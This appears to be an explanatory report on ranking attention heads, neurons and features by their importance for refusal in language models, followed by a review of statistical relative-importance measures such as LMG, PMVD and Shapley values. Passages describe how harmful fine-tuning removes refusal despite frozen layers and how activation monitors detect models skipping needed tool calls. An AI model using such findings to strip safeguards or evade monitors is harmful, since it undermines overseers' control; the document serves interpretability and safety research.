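# Ranking Heads, Neurons and Features by Their Importance for a Safety-Relevant Behavior

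## What does it mean to rank the parts of a network by importance?

An importance ranking is a list of the parts of a neural network, ordered by how much each part contributes to some behavior. Researchers make these rankings in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. In AI safety, the behavior is often refusal. A chat model should decline a request for help with a crime, and researchers want to know which of its many thousands of parts produce that response. To rank the parts, they must choose which ones to score, which number to use as a measure of the behavior, and which method to use to estimate each part's effect on that number, and each choice can change the order.

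A component, in what follows, is any part of a network that receives a score as a unit.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, which its layers update one after another. That running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. They called it a "communication channel", since it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Each layer makes two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

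state after attention = state before + attention output

state after MLP = state after attention + MLP output

The final state is therefore a sum of terms with known origins, so it is natural to speak of each component's contribution. The sum is a little misleading because removing one term also changes the later terms that depend on it.

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. Some of its weights determine which tokens it draws on, and the rest determine what it carries across. Elhage and colleagues showed that the attention output equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so researchers can score heads one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B, a common test model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

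The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes one token at a time, and its units are called neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The first determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the second is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

Neurons are numerous and hard to interpret. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. It also reports that in 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received descriptions that predicted their activity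 well (a score of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect).

Sparse autoencoders are one response to that problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the vector has dimensions. Each direction is a feature and ideally stands for one concept. The rebuilt vector only approximates the original, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate until the rebuilt activity departs from the model's own. A ranking of features therefore ranks parts of an approximation, unlike a ranking of heads or neurons, which are parts of the model itself.

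### Turning refusal into a number

A ranking also needs a score for the behavior. For refusal, the score that takes the least compute is the probability that the model starts its answer with a particular word. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, measured first-word probabilities in Llama-3 8B Instruct. On harmful requests, the model gave "I", the usual start of "I cannot", an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests, the leading word was "Here", which averaged only 0.26. The probability of "I" is therefore a reasonable proxy for refusal in that model, though other models may need other words.

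Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use a set R of refusal words and a set C of compliance words:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c), with r running over R and c over C

Here z is a word's logit, its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. When the formula gives zero, the two sets are equally likely, and each added unit multiplies the odds of refusal over compliance by about 2.7. Researchers can also apply the formula partway through the network by passing the residual stream at that point through the model's output layer. Subtracting the result before a block from the result after it gives the refusal evidence that the block added.

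A behavior score can also come from internal activity alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless instructions from its average activity on harmful ones. The score is how far the model's activity extends along that direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scored heads against a direction common to both kinds of refusal. In all three models, ablating the five highest-scoring heads lowered activity along that direction more than ablating random heads did. This links the heads to the direction but doesn't show how much ablating them would change the model's answers.

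Some scores of this kind have no sign. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) score a head for a single query by how far ablating it shifts the model's distribution over next words, and for a whole dataset by how far ablating it rotates the main directions of internal activity. Because these scores are unsigned, a head whose ablation made the model refuse more firmly would also score high. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from them probably leads toward compliance. This is plausible for the first few words but remains an assumption.

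A judgment of the whole answer is the score closest to what people care about. Arditi and colleagues judged answers in two ways, by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using a safety classifier. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had a language model label each answer as a refusal, compliance or unusable. A second model's labels agreed with the first's at a kappa of 0.88, where kappa corrects for chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When a native speaker checked the Telugu labels, kappa was only 0.56.

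Different judges can disagree much more than that. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that phrase matching and a safety classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of these cases, the classifier rated the answer safe although it contained no refusal phrase. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. The evaluators rated between 1.9% and 7.7% of the answers harmful. One found more than twice as many harmful answers from Llama-2 as from Llama-3, another found more than twice as many from Llama-3, and the human labels showed little difference. The choice of judge can therefore change which model ranks as more harmful, and presumably also which of two heads ranks as more important when removing either has a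 small effect.

Verdicts also take a lot of compute, since the model has to write a full answer for every component under test, and a yes-or-no verdict has no useful gradient. First-word and internal scores avoid both problems, but they may measure something different. Weng and colleagues studied 18 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In all 36 versions, a simple classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts better using attention outputs than using MLP outputs. Yet in all 18 post-trained models, the MLPs added more refusal evidence specific to harmful prompts than attention did. Which type of block ranks first therefore depends on whether the score measures information about harm or the push toward refusal.

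### Scores, rankings and top sets

An importance score is a number assigned to one component. Sorting the components by score gives a ranking, and keeping those above a cutoff gives a top set. Papers often treat all three as the same result.

*First Token Matters* (2026), a study of refusal in reasoning models, scores the connections running out of each attention head, adds up the positive scores for each head, sorts the heads by that total and keeps 200 as candidate "safety heads". The total ignores whatever a head does against refusal, so including negative scores could change the order. The cutoff also matters, since 200 heads are about a fifth of those in Llama-3.1-8B and about a quarter of the 784 in Qwen2.5-7B, the two models in the study.

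Each step also discards information. Suppose four heads score 0.40, 0.39, 0.05 and 0.04. The ranking hides the wide gap between 0.39 and 0.05. A top set of three then includes a head that does almost nothing and excludes one with nearly the same score, and a little noise would swap them. So the top set can be unstable even when the scores are reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies automatic ratings of how well researchers have explained features, measures score reliability (the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features) separately from the overlap of top sets.

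The usual measure of that overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index:

IoU(A, B) = number of items in both A and B / number of items in A or B

If two top-ten lists share six heads, they contain 14 different heads between them, so their IoU is 6/14, or 0.43. This is lower than most people expect for lists that are 60% the same. An IoU also needs a baseline, because large sets overlap by chance. Two random sets of 200 heads out of 1,024 would share about 39, for an IoU near 0.11.

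High overlap can also be a problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) selected the top components for several unrelated tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, under one gradient-based method, the sets for any two tasks had an IoU between 0.62 and 1.00. A set that ranks highest for both logic puzzles and grammar probably contains components that the model needs for nearly everything, and a researcher who looked only at refusal could mistake them for safety components.

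Rank correlation compares two complete orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. Kendall's version takes every pair of components and subtracts the share of pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order. For a sense of scale, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ranked the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on one grammatical task with several kinds of ablation. Against a common reference method, the rank correlations ran from 0.59 to 0.91.

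Two rankings can score high on rank correlation and low on IoU, or the reverse. If two rankings of 1,000 heads agree everywhere except that the top ten heads swap places with the next ten, Spearman's correlation is 0.99999 but the top-ten IoU is zero. If the rankings instead share the same top ten in the same order and the other 990 heads are shuffled at random, the IoU is 1 but the correlation is about 0.03. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) accounts for this by reporting the overlap along with Kendall's correlation for both the full ranking and the top of the ranking alone.

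### What people want a ranking for

One use of a ranking is to explain how a model, as it stands, does a task on a given kind of prompt. Li and Janson define a component's importance as how much worse the model does the task without it, when the rest of the network is not retrained to compensate.

A company that fine-tunes a model on customers' data may want to freeze the components behind refusal so that the new training cannot erode them. It needs to know whether refusal would survive while everything else is free to change. Lee and colleagues tested this on six models. They first damaged refusal by training on harmful examples, then located the depth at which restoring the original model's internal state brought refusal back. Next they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training. Although the location was right as an explanation, refusal still fell to nearly zero in all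 six models with 100 harmful examples, because changes in the unfrozen layers were enough to remove it. With fewer examples, freezing those layers helped, fully or partly, on the four models they tested that way.

Monitoring depends on what an observer can read from a component, whether or not the component causes anything. Developers like such monitors because they take little compute. They reuse activity inside the model and need no second language model to process the output, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, could detect from one or two neurons that a model was about to skip a tool call it needed. But when they used 3% of all neurons, random sets with the same spread over layers worked almost as well as the top-ranked ones. The difference in AUC, a detection score where 0.5 is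 chance and 1 is perfect, was at most 0.011. Altering the neurons that the detector relied on changed behavior no more than altering control neurons did. When the signal is that widespread, a developer choosing what to monitor may care less about rank than about whether the monitor will still work after the model is updated, since a monitor depends on the internal geometry of one version of the model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out.

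### Four families of measure and a shared difficulty

Magnitude measures score a component by the size of its weights or its activity, assuming that components with larger values tend to have larger effects. Gradient attribution uses how fast the behavior score changes when the component's output changes slightly. Ablation replaces the component's output with an uninformative value and records the change in the behavior score. A Shapley value is the average change in the behavior score when the component is added, taken over every order in which the components could be added.

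All of them have difficulty when components duplicate each other. Suppose two heads both carry the signal that a request is harmful, and the model refuses with probability 0.95 if at least one head is intact and 0.05 if neither is. Removing one head changes nothing, so each seems to have zero importance, even though removing both lowers the refusal probability by 0.90. Scoring each head by what it adds when the other is absent gives each a score of 0.90, which counts the same refusals twice. Splitting the effect evenly gives each head 0.45, which adds up to the right total, but removing or adding a single head never changes the probability by that amount.

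Real networks show signs of the same thing. Weng and colleagues found that a classifier could use some MLP outputs to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, yet adding those outputs to the residual stream made the prompts no easier to separate. One explanation they offer is that attention had already put the information there. If so, the two blocks carry the same information, and measuring how much of it the stream holds cannot determine how much credit each block deserves.

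## Why do statisticians disagree about how to rank correlated predictors?

When two attention heads carry the same signal, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. Statisticians faced the same problem decades earlier in linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors (columns of data). People who fit a regression often want to know which predictor matters most. When predictors are correlated, statisticians have several ways to rank them, and the rankings can conflict even when they know the true model exactly.

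### The term that belongs to two predictors

A linear regression with two predictors has the form

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε

The coefficient β₁ is the change in the outcome Y when X₁ rises by one unit and X₂ stays fixed. The last term, ε, is an error unrelated to either predictor. R² measures how well a regression does by the share of the variance of Y that it explains. The variance is the average squared distance of Y from its mean.

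Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, writes the variance as a sum:

var(Y) = β₁²v₁ + β₂²v₂ + 2β₁β₂√(v₁v₂)ρ + σ²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the predictors, ρ is their correlation and σ² is the variance of the error. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the term with ρ vanishes, each predictor has its own term, and the usual measures of importance give the same result. If they are correlated, the term with ρ contains both coefficients, and the equation does not determine how to divide that term between the predictors.

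Suppose X₁ and X₂ have coefficients 2 and 1, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.5. The explained variance is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, where the final 2 is the shared term. One way to divide the 7 is to add the predictors one at a time and credit each with the explained variance it adds. If X₁ enters first, it explains 6.25 and X₂ adds 0.75. If X₂ enters first, it explains 4 and X₁ adds 3. The first predictor gets the whole shared term, plus part of the other's own term, because it can partly stand in for the other. X₁ therefore looks about eight times as important as X₂ if it enters first, but less important than X₂ if it enters second.

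### Measures that rest on one comparison

The simplest measure is the squared marginal correlation, which is the R² of a regression on one predictor alone. It doesn't depend on which other predictors are in the model, but it can miss an important one. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (Chang and Chen, 2025) tests rankings on such a case. Three predictors have coefficients of 5 and correlate with each other at ρ. A fourth has a coefficient of −15√ρ and correlates with each of them at √ρ. If ρ is 0.36, the fourth coefficient is −9, the largest in magnitude. Yet that predictor has zero marginal correlation with the outcome, because its own effect of −9 cancels the effect of 3 × 5 × 0.6 = 9 that comes from its correlation with the other three.

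The squared standardized coefficient is β²v divided by the variance of Y. In the example with coefficients 2 and 1, β²v is 4 for one predictor and 1 for the other, which leaves out the 2 they share. Multiplying by v makes the result the same whether height is measured in centimeters or meters. However, Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, agrees with critics who find this rescaling artificial when predictors are correlated. A standardized coefficient still describes a change in one predictor with all the others held fixed, and correlated predictors rarely change that way.

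Usefulness, a name that Darlington used in 1968, is the gain in R² when a predictor enters after all the others. For two predictors with unexplained overlap removed, the gain in explained variance is

usefulness of X₁ = β₁²v₁(1 − ρ²)

This gives 3 and 0.75 in the same example, so 3.25 of the 7 goes to neither predictor. Usefulness ranks predictors the same way as the t-statistic (a coefficient divided by its standard error), which every regression program prints. The counterpart of usefulness for other kinds of model is LOCO (leave one covariate out).

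In 1960 Hoffman proposed measuring a predictor's importance by multiplying its standardized coefficient by its marginal correlation with the outcome, and in 1987 Pratt defended this product with a set of axioms. The products always add up to R², but some of them can be negative. For example, if two predictors have unit variances, a correlation of 0.8, and coefficients of 0.5 and −1, the explained variance is 0.45 and their contributions are −0.15 and 0.60. Most statisticians reject a measure that can give one predictor a negative share and another more than the total. Its current advocates treat a negative share as a warning and find the cause before drawing any conclusion about importance.

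### Measures that average over orders

If the trouble with adding predictors one at a time is that the order matters, an analyst can try every order and take the average. That is LMG, which gets its name from a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold:

LMG(X₁) = (1/p!) × Σ (gain in explained variance when X₁ enters), summed over all p! orders

Here p is the number of predictors. LMG is the Shapley value applied to explained variance, and researchers in several fields have reinvented it under other names. For two predictors, Grömping reduces it to

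LMG(X₁) = β₁²v₁ + β₁β₂√(v₁v₂)ρ + ½(β₂²v₂ − β₁²v₁)ρ²

Each predictor keeps its own term and receives half of the shared term. The last part moves credit from the predictor whose own term is larger to the other, and it moves more when the correlation is stronger. With coefficients of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the shares are 4.625 and 2.375.

Feldman's alternative, proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), averages the same gains but gives some orders more weight than others. The weight of an order is proportional to

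L = Π 1 / (explained variance still missing after the first i predictors), for i from 1 to p − 1

An order therefore counts heavily if its early predictors leave little for the later ones to explain. Grömping computed the weights for three predictors with coefficients 4, 1 and 0.3, where neighboring predictors correlate at 0.5. The order from largest to smallest coefficient received a weight of 0.83, while LMG gives each of the six orders 0.17. For two predictors, the result is

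PMVD(X₁) = β₁²v₁ + [β₁²v₁ / (β₁²v₁ + β₂²v₂)] × 2β₁β₂√(v₁v₂)ρ

The predictors now divide the shared term in proportion to their own terms. In the running example, the shares are 5.6 and 1.4. This rule holds only when there are two predictors.

LMG's averaging takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate regression for every subset of predictors, or more than a million regressions for 20 predictors. Shabuz and Garthwaite (2019), in *Contribution of Individual Variables to the Regression Sum of Squares*, report that one program handled 12 predictors in 0.28 seconds but could not handle 20. Their simulations suggest that a sample of 500 random orders approximates LMG well.

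Relative weights, which J. W. Johnson introduced in 2000, avoid the subsets altogether. An analyst first replaces the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins that are as close to the originals as possible. The next step is to square each stand-in's correlation with the outcome, which divides R² without ambiguity because the stand-ins don't overlap. Finally, the analyst passes that credit back to the original predictors:

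relative weight of Xᵢ = Σ corr(Xᵢ, Zⱼ)² × corr(Zⱼ, Y)², summed over the stand-ins Zⱼ

This method equals LMG exactly with two predictors and approximates it with more. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, simulated a wide range of correlation patterns and found that the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.94 with three predictors to 0.88 with ten. The approximation is least accurate when all the predictors share one common factor. Every stand-in then resembles every predictor about equally, so the method underrates strong predictors and overrates weak ones.

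Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that the theory behind relative weights was flawed and that researchers should stop using them. Chang and Chen defend the method as a practical way to approximate LMG, whatever its original justification. Their defense depends on LMG being the right measure, so any objection to LMG also applies to relative weights.

### One known model, three rankings

An example with three predictors, each with variance 1, shows how far the measures can diverge. X₁ and X₂ correlate at 0.9, and X₃ is independent of both. The coefficients are 0 for X₁, 1 for X₂ and √0.3 (about 0.55) for X₃, so the explained variance is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. These are the true values, so noise or a small sample can't explain any disagreement between the measures.

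X₃ has no overlap with the other predictors, and every measure gives it 0.30. X₁ explains 0.81 of the variance on its own (0.9² = 0.81), but adds nothing once X₂ is in the model. X₂ explains 1 on its own and adds 0.19 after X₁. X₁ enters before X₂ in half of the six orders, so LMG gives X₁ an average of 0.405 and X₂ an average of 0.595. PMVD puts all its weight on the orders in which X₁ enters last, because X₂ and X₃ together already explain everything the full model explains.

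| Measure, in units of explained variance | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Sum | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared marginal correlation | 0.81 | 1 | 0.30 | 2.11 | X₂, X₁, X₃ |
| Squared standardized coefficient | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 | X₂, X₃, X₁ |
| Usefulness | 0 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 | X₃, X₂, X₁ |
| Hoffman-Pratt product | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 | X₂, X₃, X₁ |
| LMG | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.30 | 1.30 | X₂, X₁, X₃ |
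| Relative weights | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.30 | 1.30 | X₂, X₁, X₃ |
| PMVD | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 | X₂, X₃, X₁ |

Usefulness ranks X₃ first, although X₂ has nearly twice its coefficient, because X₁ could replace most of what X₂ provides. An analyst who kept only the top-ranked predictor would explain a variance of 0.30 instead of the 1 that X₂ explains. LMG ranks X₂ first and X₁ second, which gives the best single predictor but not the best pair. X₁ explains nothing beyond what X₂ already does, while X₂ and X₃ together explain everything. PMVD ranks X₂ first and X₃ second, so it gives both the best single predictor and the best pair.

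LMG may still be good at selecting predictors in other cases. Earlier authors cautioned against using it that way, but Chang and Chen found that prediction models built from LMG-type rankings were often better than the lasso, a standard selection method that shrinks some coefficients to zero. The rankings did especially well when there were clusters of highly correlated predictors. The example has only one such cluster and a predictor whose coefficient is exactly zero, which is the hardest case for LMG.

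### Should a zero coefficient mean zero importance?

Feldman proposed four criteria for dividing explained variance, and Grömping uses them to compare LMG with PMVD:

- Proper decomposition: the shares add up to the explained variance.
- Non-negativity: no share is below zero.
- Exclusion: a predictor whose coefficient is zero has a share of zero.
- Inclusion: a predictor whose coefficient isn't zero has a share other than zero.

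Usefulness fails the first criterion, and the Hoffman-Pratt product fails the second. LMG fails exclusion because it gives X₁ a share of 0.405. PMVD satisfies all four criteria, and Grömping knows of no other decomposition that satisfies both non-negativity and exclusion. PMVD is therefore the method to choose if all four are mandatory. Grömping accepts the first two as indispensable but disputes exclusion.

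Feldman (2007), in *A Theory of Attribution*, argues that without exclusion, a predictor can look important just because it correlates with predictors that belong in the true model. In the example, X₁ does not appear in the equation for Y, and a model without it would predict equally well. Exclusion also keeps importance close to statistical significance, since a predictor with a coefficient of zero adds nothing when it enters the model last.

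Feldman supports this with a theorem about the weights on orders. An analyst can treat an order's weight as the probability that it ranks the predictors correctly by importance. Feldman requires that the weights not depend on how the predictors are labeled, that their formula be a simple sum or product, and that a predictor with no overlap not affect the probabilities of the other predictors' orders. Only LMG's equal weights and PMVD's unequal ones meet these conditions. Adding exclusion leaves only PMVD, but adding a form of inclusion, under which a predictor that contributes in any order must receive some credit, leaves only LMG. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to prefer exclusion.

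Shabuz and Garthwaite mention another objection to LMG that favors PMVD. A predictor's importance in the full model arguably shouldn't depend on how it performs in smaller models that nobody intends to use. Under LMG, all of X₁'s credit comes from models that leave out X₂.

Grömping replies with two causal diagrams. In one, X₁ influences X₂, X₃ and Y directly, and X₂ and X₃ also influence Y. Deleting the arrow from X₁ to Y makes the coefficient of X₁ zero, but X₁ still influences Y through the other two predictors. In the other, X₁ and X₂ trade places, so X₂ influences X₁, X₃ and Y directly. Deleting the arrow from X₁ to Y again makes the coefficient of X₁ zero, but now X₁ has no influence on Y. Both diagrams imply the same form of regression, so we can't tell from the regression which diagram is right. Giving X₁ a share of zero would be reasonable under the second diagram but wrong under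 the first.

In the worked example, suppose X₁ causes X₂, which causes Y. Raising X₁ by one unit then raises Y by 0.9 on average, and X₁ is the origin of 0.81 of the variance in Y. If X₂ causes X₁ instead, changing X₁ does nothing to Y, so its causal share is zero. LMG's 0.405 is halfway between these two shares, so it is off by 0.405 in either case, while PMVD's zero is either exactly right or off by 0.81. Grömping describes LMG's equalizing as a precaution against uncertainty about the causal structure, but nothing in the data justifies treating the two structures as equally likely. A hidden common cause could also produce the correlation between X₁ and X₂, and then X₁ would again have no influence on Y.

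Feldman accepts that LMG gives credit for indirect effects and PMVD doesn't, but recommends modeling those effects explicitly. If an analyst assumes that X₁ acts through X₂, the variance X₁ explains indirectly is the variance of Y multiplied by the R² of each link in the chain. In the example this gives 0.81, which is correct under that assumption. The advice is sound if the analyst knows the direction of causation, but people usually turn to a measure of relative importance because they don't know it.

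Much of the dispute is therefore about what the ranking is for. Grömping agrees that exclusion is reasonable for prediction when all the other predictors are available. In *The Importance of Variable Importance*, Coleman (2022) likewise recommends PMVD for prediction and LMG for explanation and for choosing where to intervene. Coleman also argues for keeping indirect causes on the list because the direct cause may be impossible or illegal to change, or more expensive to change than an earlier cause.

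The two measures also behave differently when predictors are nearly identical. With coefficients of 2 and 1 again, as the correlation approaches 1, the explained variance approaches 9, LMG's shares approach 4.5 each, and PMVD's approach 7.2 and 1.8. At a correlation of exactly 1, the data contain no information about which predictor should get more, so an equal split seems right. Near 1, an analyst must estimate the two coefficients from very little independent variation, and PMVD's shares depend heavily on those estimates. Grömping found a related problem in simulations with four predictors and 500 repetitions per setting. PMVD's estimates were distinctly more variable than LMG's when predictors were positively correlated, though they were very stable for predictors whose true coefficients were zero, as one would expect from exclusion.

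Feldman's own data, from a 1969 magazine survey, show how much the choice can matter. The data include 601 responses from people in their first marriages. One regression predicted marital happiness from seven variables, including age and years married, which correlate at 0.78. Years married came first under both LMG (35% of the explained variance) and PMVD (59%). Age came second under LMG with 20%, but fifth under PMVD with 4%. Education ranked first by t-statistic, and so by usefulness, partly because age could replace some of what years married contributed.

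When Feldman dropped age from the model, the LMG share of years married rose from 35% to 51%. Feldman sees this as a sign that LMG is too sensitive to which predictors the analyst includes. But if a measure divides credit among overlapping predictors, removing one has to increase the credit given to those that remain. All these rankings concern only the 9% of the variance in marital happiness that the whole model explained.

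Such reversals are not typical. In the same survey, LMG, PMVD and the t-statistics all ranked the predictors of infidelity identically. Grömping applied the measures to five predictors of fertility in 182 Swiss provinces. Every measure except the one that depends on a fixed order ranked education first. Most ranked army exam results second and infant mortality last, although the shares varied widely. LMG and PMVD differ most when predictors correlate strongly and their coefficients are very unequal, as in the worked example.

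### Dominance analysis and pairs without a ranking

Every measure described so far gives each predictor a single number, so it can always rank the predictors. Budescu's dominance analysis (1993) compares predictors in pairs and doesn't always produce a ranking. *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis* (Luchman, 2024) describes its three levels.

One predictor has general dominance over another if its LMG score is higher. Conditional dominance requires a higher average gain at every position, whether the predictor enters the model first, last or in between. Complete dominance requires the predictor to add more than its rival to every subset of the remaining predictors. Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but the reverse implications don't hold.

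As an example, Luchman predicts the fuel economy of cars from the number of cylinders, the type of transmission and the number of carburetors. On their own, these explain 73%, 36% and 30% of the variance. When each is added to a model that already contains the other two, they explain another 11, 7 and 5 percentage points. Although the predictors overlap a great deal, their order is the same whichever of the others are in the model, so cylinders completely dominate transmission, which completely dominates carburetors.

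In the three-predictor example, by contrast, X₂ completely dominates X₁, but no other pair shows complete dominance. On its own, X₁ explains 0.81 and X₃ explains 0.30, but after X₂ has entered, X₁ adds nothing and X₃ still adds 0.30. Similarly, X₂ explains more than X₃ on its own, but after X₁ has entered, X₂ adds only 0.19, less than X₃ does. Averaging the gains at each position doesn't settle how X₃ ranks against the other two, because it adds less than both when it enters first and more than both when it enters last. X₁ and X₂ are also the only pair on which all seven measures in the table agree, and the three rankings differ only in where they put X₃.

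Testing for complete dominance requires comparing each pair of predictors across every subset of the others, so 20 predictors mean 190 pairs with 262,144 comparisons each. Grömping also finds the resulting pattern confusing and would rather spend the effort on a better model, since dominance analysis remains crude however much detail it provides. With few predictors, though, complete dominance has an advantage over a single list because it leaves a pair unranked when their order depends on which other predictors are in the model. LMG ranks X₁ above X₃, 0.405 to 0.30, without showing that the order reverses once X₂ is present.

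### Doubts about the question itself

Some statisticians think the search for the right measure is misguided. Ehrenberg titled a 1990 article "The Unimportance of Relative Importance", and Stufken and Christensen expressed reservations two years later. Grömping, who has done much to develop and compare these measures, agrees with part of the criticism, because a model of how the predictors affect each other and the outcome is far more useful than a list of shares and makes the list almost unnecessary.

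Grömping also warns that an intervention can change the correlations on which a ranking depends. Suppose that X₁ causes X₂ in the worked example, and that someone then sets X₂ without regard to X₁. This removes the correlation between them, and with it all of X₁'s influence on Y. The LMG share of X₁ drops from 0.405 to zero, although the equation for Y hasn't changed. The original ranking described the original data accurately, but it was a poor guide to the effects of the intervention.

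Others accept the question but doubt that it has a single answer. Shabuz and Garthwaite state that no unique measure of importance exists for correlated predictors. Grömping predicts in the 2015 review that "there will never be an agreed unique allocation of importances" for them, and that even the definition of importance may remain unsettled. This objection applies most strongly to people who report one ranking as though it followed from the data alone.

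Grömping nevertheless considers the measures useful for a rough assessment when no good theory is available, and suggests computing both LMG and PMVD. In the worked example, comparing them is informative even without knowing the coefficients. X₃ receives 0.30 from both methods, so its score doesn't depend on how they divide shared credit. X₁ receives 0.405 from one and zero from the other, so its entire score comes from overlap with another predictor. Whether that overlap should count depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the regression.

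## Does averaging over every subset settle the dispute?

LMG applies only to linear regression, but analysts can use the same averaging with any prediction method and any measure of accuracy. The general form is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Some statisticians present it as a solution to the problem of correlated predictors. Others think an analyst learns as much by dropping one predictor and measuring how much accuracy falls, which takes far less computation.

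### Dropping a predictor once or in every possible model

The simpler measure is LOCO, the counterpart of usefulness for any kind of model. Let μ(X) be the best prediction of Y from all the predictors, and μ₋ⱼ(X) the best prediction from all of them except Xⱼ, where "best" means having the smallest average squared error. Then

LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

where E is the average over the population. LOCO is therefore the rise in squared error when an analyst drops Xⱼ and predicts from the rest.

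The Shapley value starts from a value function v(S), which measures how well a set of predictors S does without the others. Such a set is called a coalition. With squared error, v(S) is usually the amount by which the coalition reduces the error of always guessing the mean of Y. The Shapley value of predictor j, out of d predictors, is

φⱼ = Σ w(S) × [v(S with j) − v(S)], summed over every coalition S that lacks j

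w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

where |S| is the number of predictors in S. The weights follow a simple rule. Each coalition size from 0 to d − 1 has a total weight of 1/d, and all coalitions of that size share it equally.

The term in square brackets is the drop in error when j joins S, which is the LOCO of j in a smaller model. With squared error, the Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of LOCO over submodels, as Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out in *Feature Importance*. The full model's LOCO is one term in that average, with weight 1/d.

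Averaging the LOCO of X₁ over submodels in the earlier three-predictor example therefore gives 0.405, the same as LMG.

### What the four axioms assume

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms, and papers that use it often cite them as its justification. Applied to predictors, each axiom makes an assumption about importance:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set. This treats importance as a fixed total to divide.
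- Symmetry: two predictors that add the same amount to every coalition have equal scores. A predictor and an exact copy of it are then equally important, even if only one of them affects the outcome.
- Dummy: a predictor that adds nothing to any coalition has a score of zero. This is weaker than exclusion, because a predictor with a coefficient of zero can still add something when a correlated predictor is missing.
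- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each score is the sum of the two corresponding scores. Importance for a combined task is then the total of importance for its parts.

Symmetry and efficiency are incompatible with exclusion when predictors are identical. If X₁ is a copy of X₂ and only X₂ is in the equation, exclusion assigns X₁ zero credit, and symmetry then assigns X₂ zero as well. The variance they explain is credited to neither, which violates efficiency. The theorem also takes the value function as given, so it can't be used to choose one.

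### The case against Shapley values

Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values are much more complicated than LOCO and offer little beyond it. Their main example is

Y = βX₁ + γ(X₂ + … + X_d) + ε

where every predictor has a variance of 1. They ask how important X₁ is when the predictors are either independent or identical.

| Predictors with an effect | Relation between predictors | LOCO of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
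|---|---|---|---|
| Only X₁ | Independent | β² | β² |
| Only X₁ | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| All except X₁ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| All except X₁ | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

The last entry differs from the 2023 preprint, which prints γ²d². If all the predictors are identical and X₁ has no effect of its own, the model reduces to Y = γ(d − 1)X₁ + ε. Any single predictor then explains the full γ²(d − 1)², so by symmetry each of the d predictors gets an equal share. With ten predictors and γ = 1, each gets 8.1 of a total of 81, while the printed formula would give each 100. A more general formula earlier in the preprint also gives 8.1. This error doesn't affect the argument, since X₁ still gets credit without having an effect. The version published in 2024 still recommends a modified LOCO.

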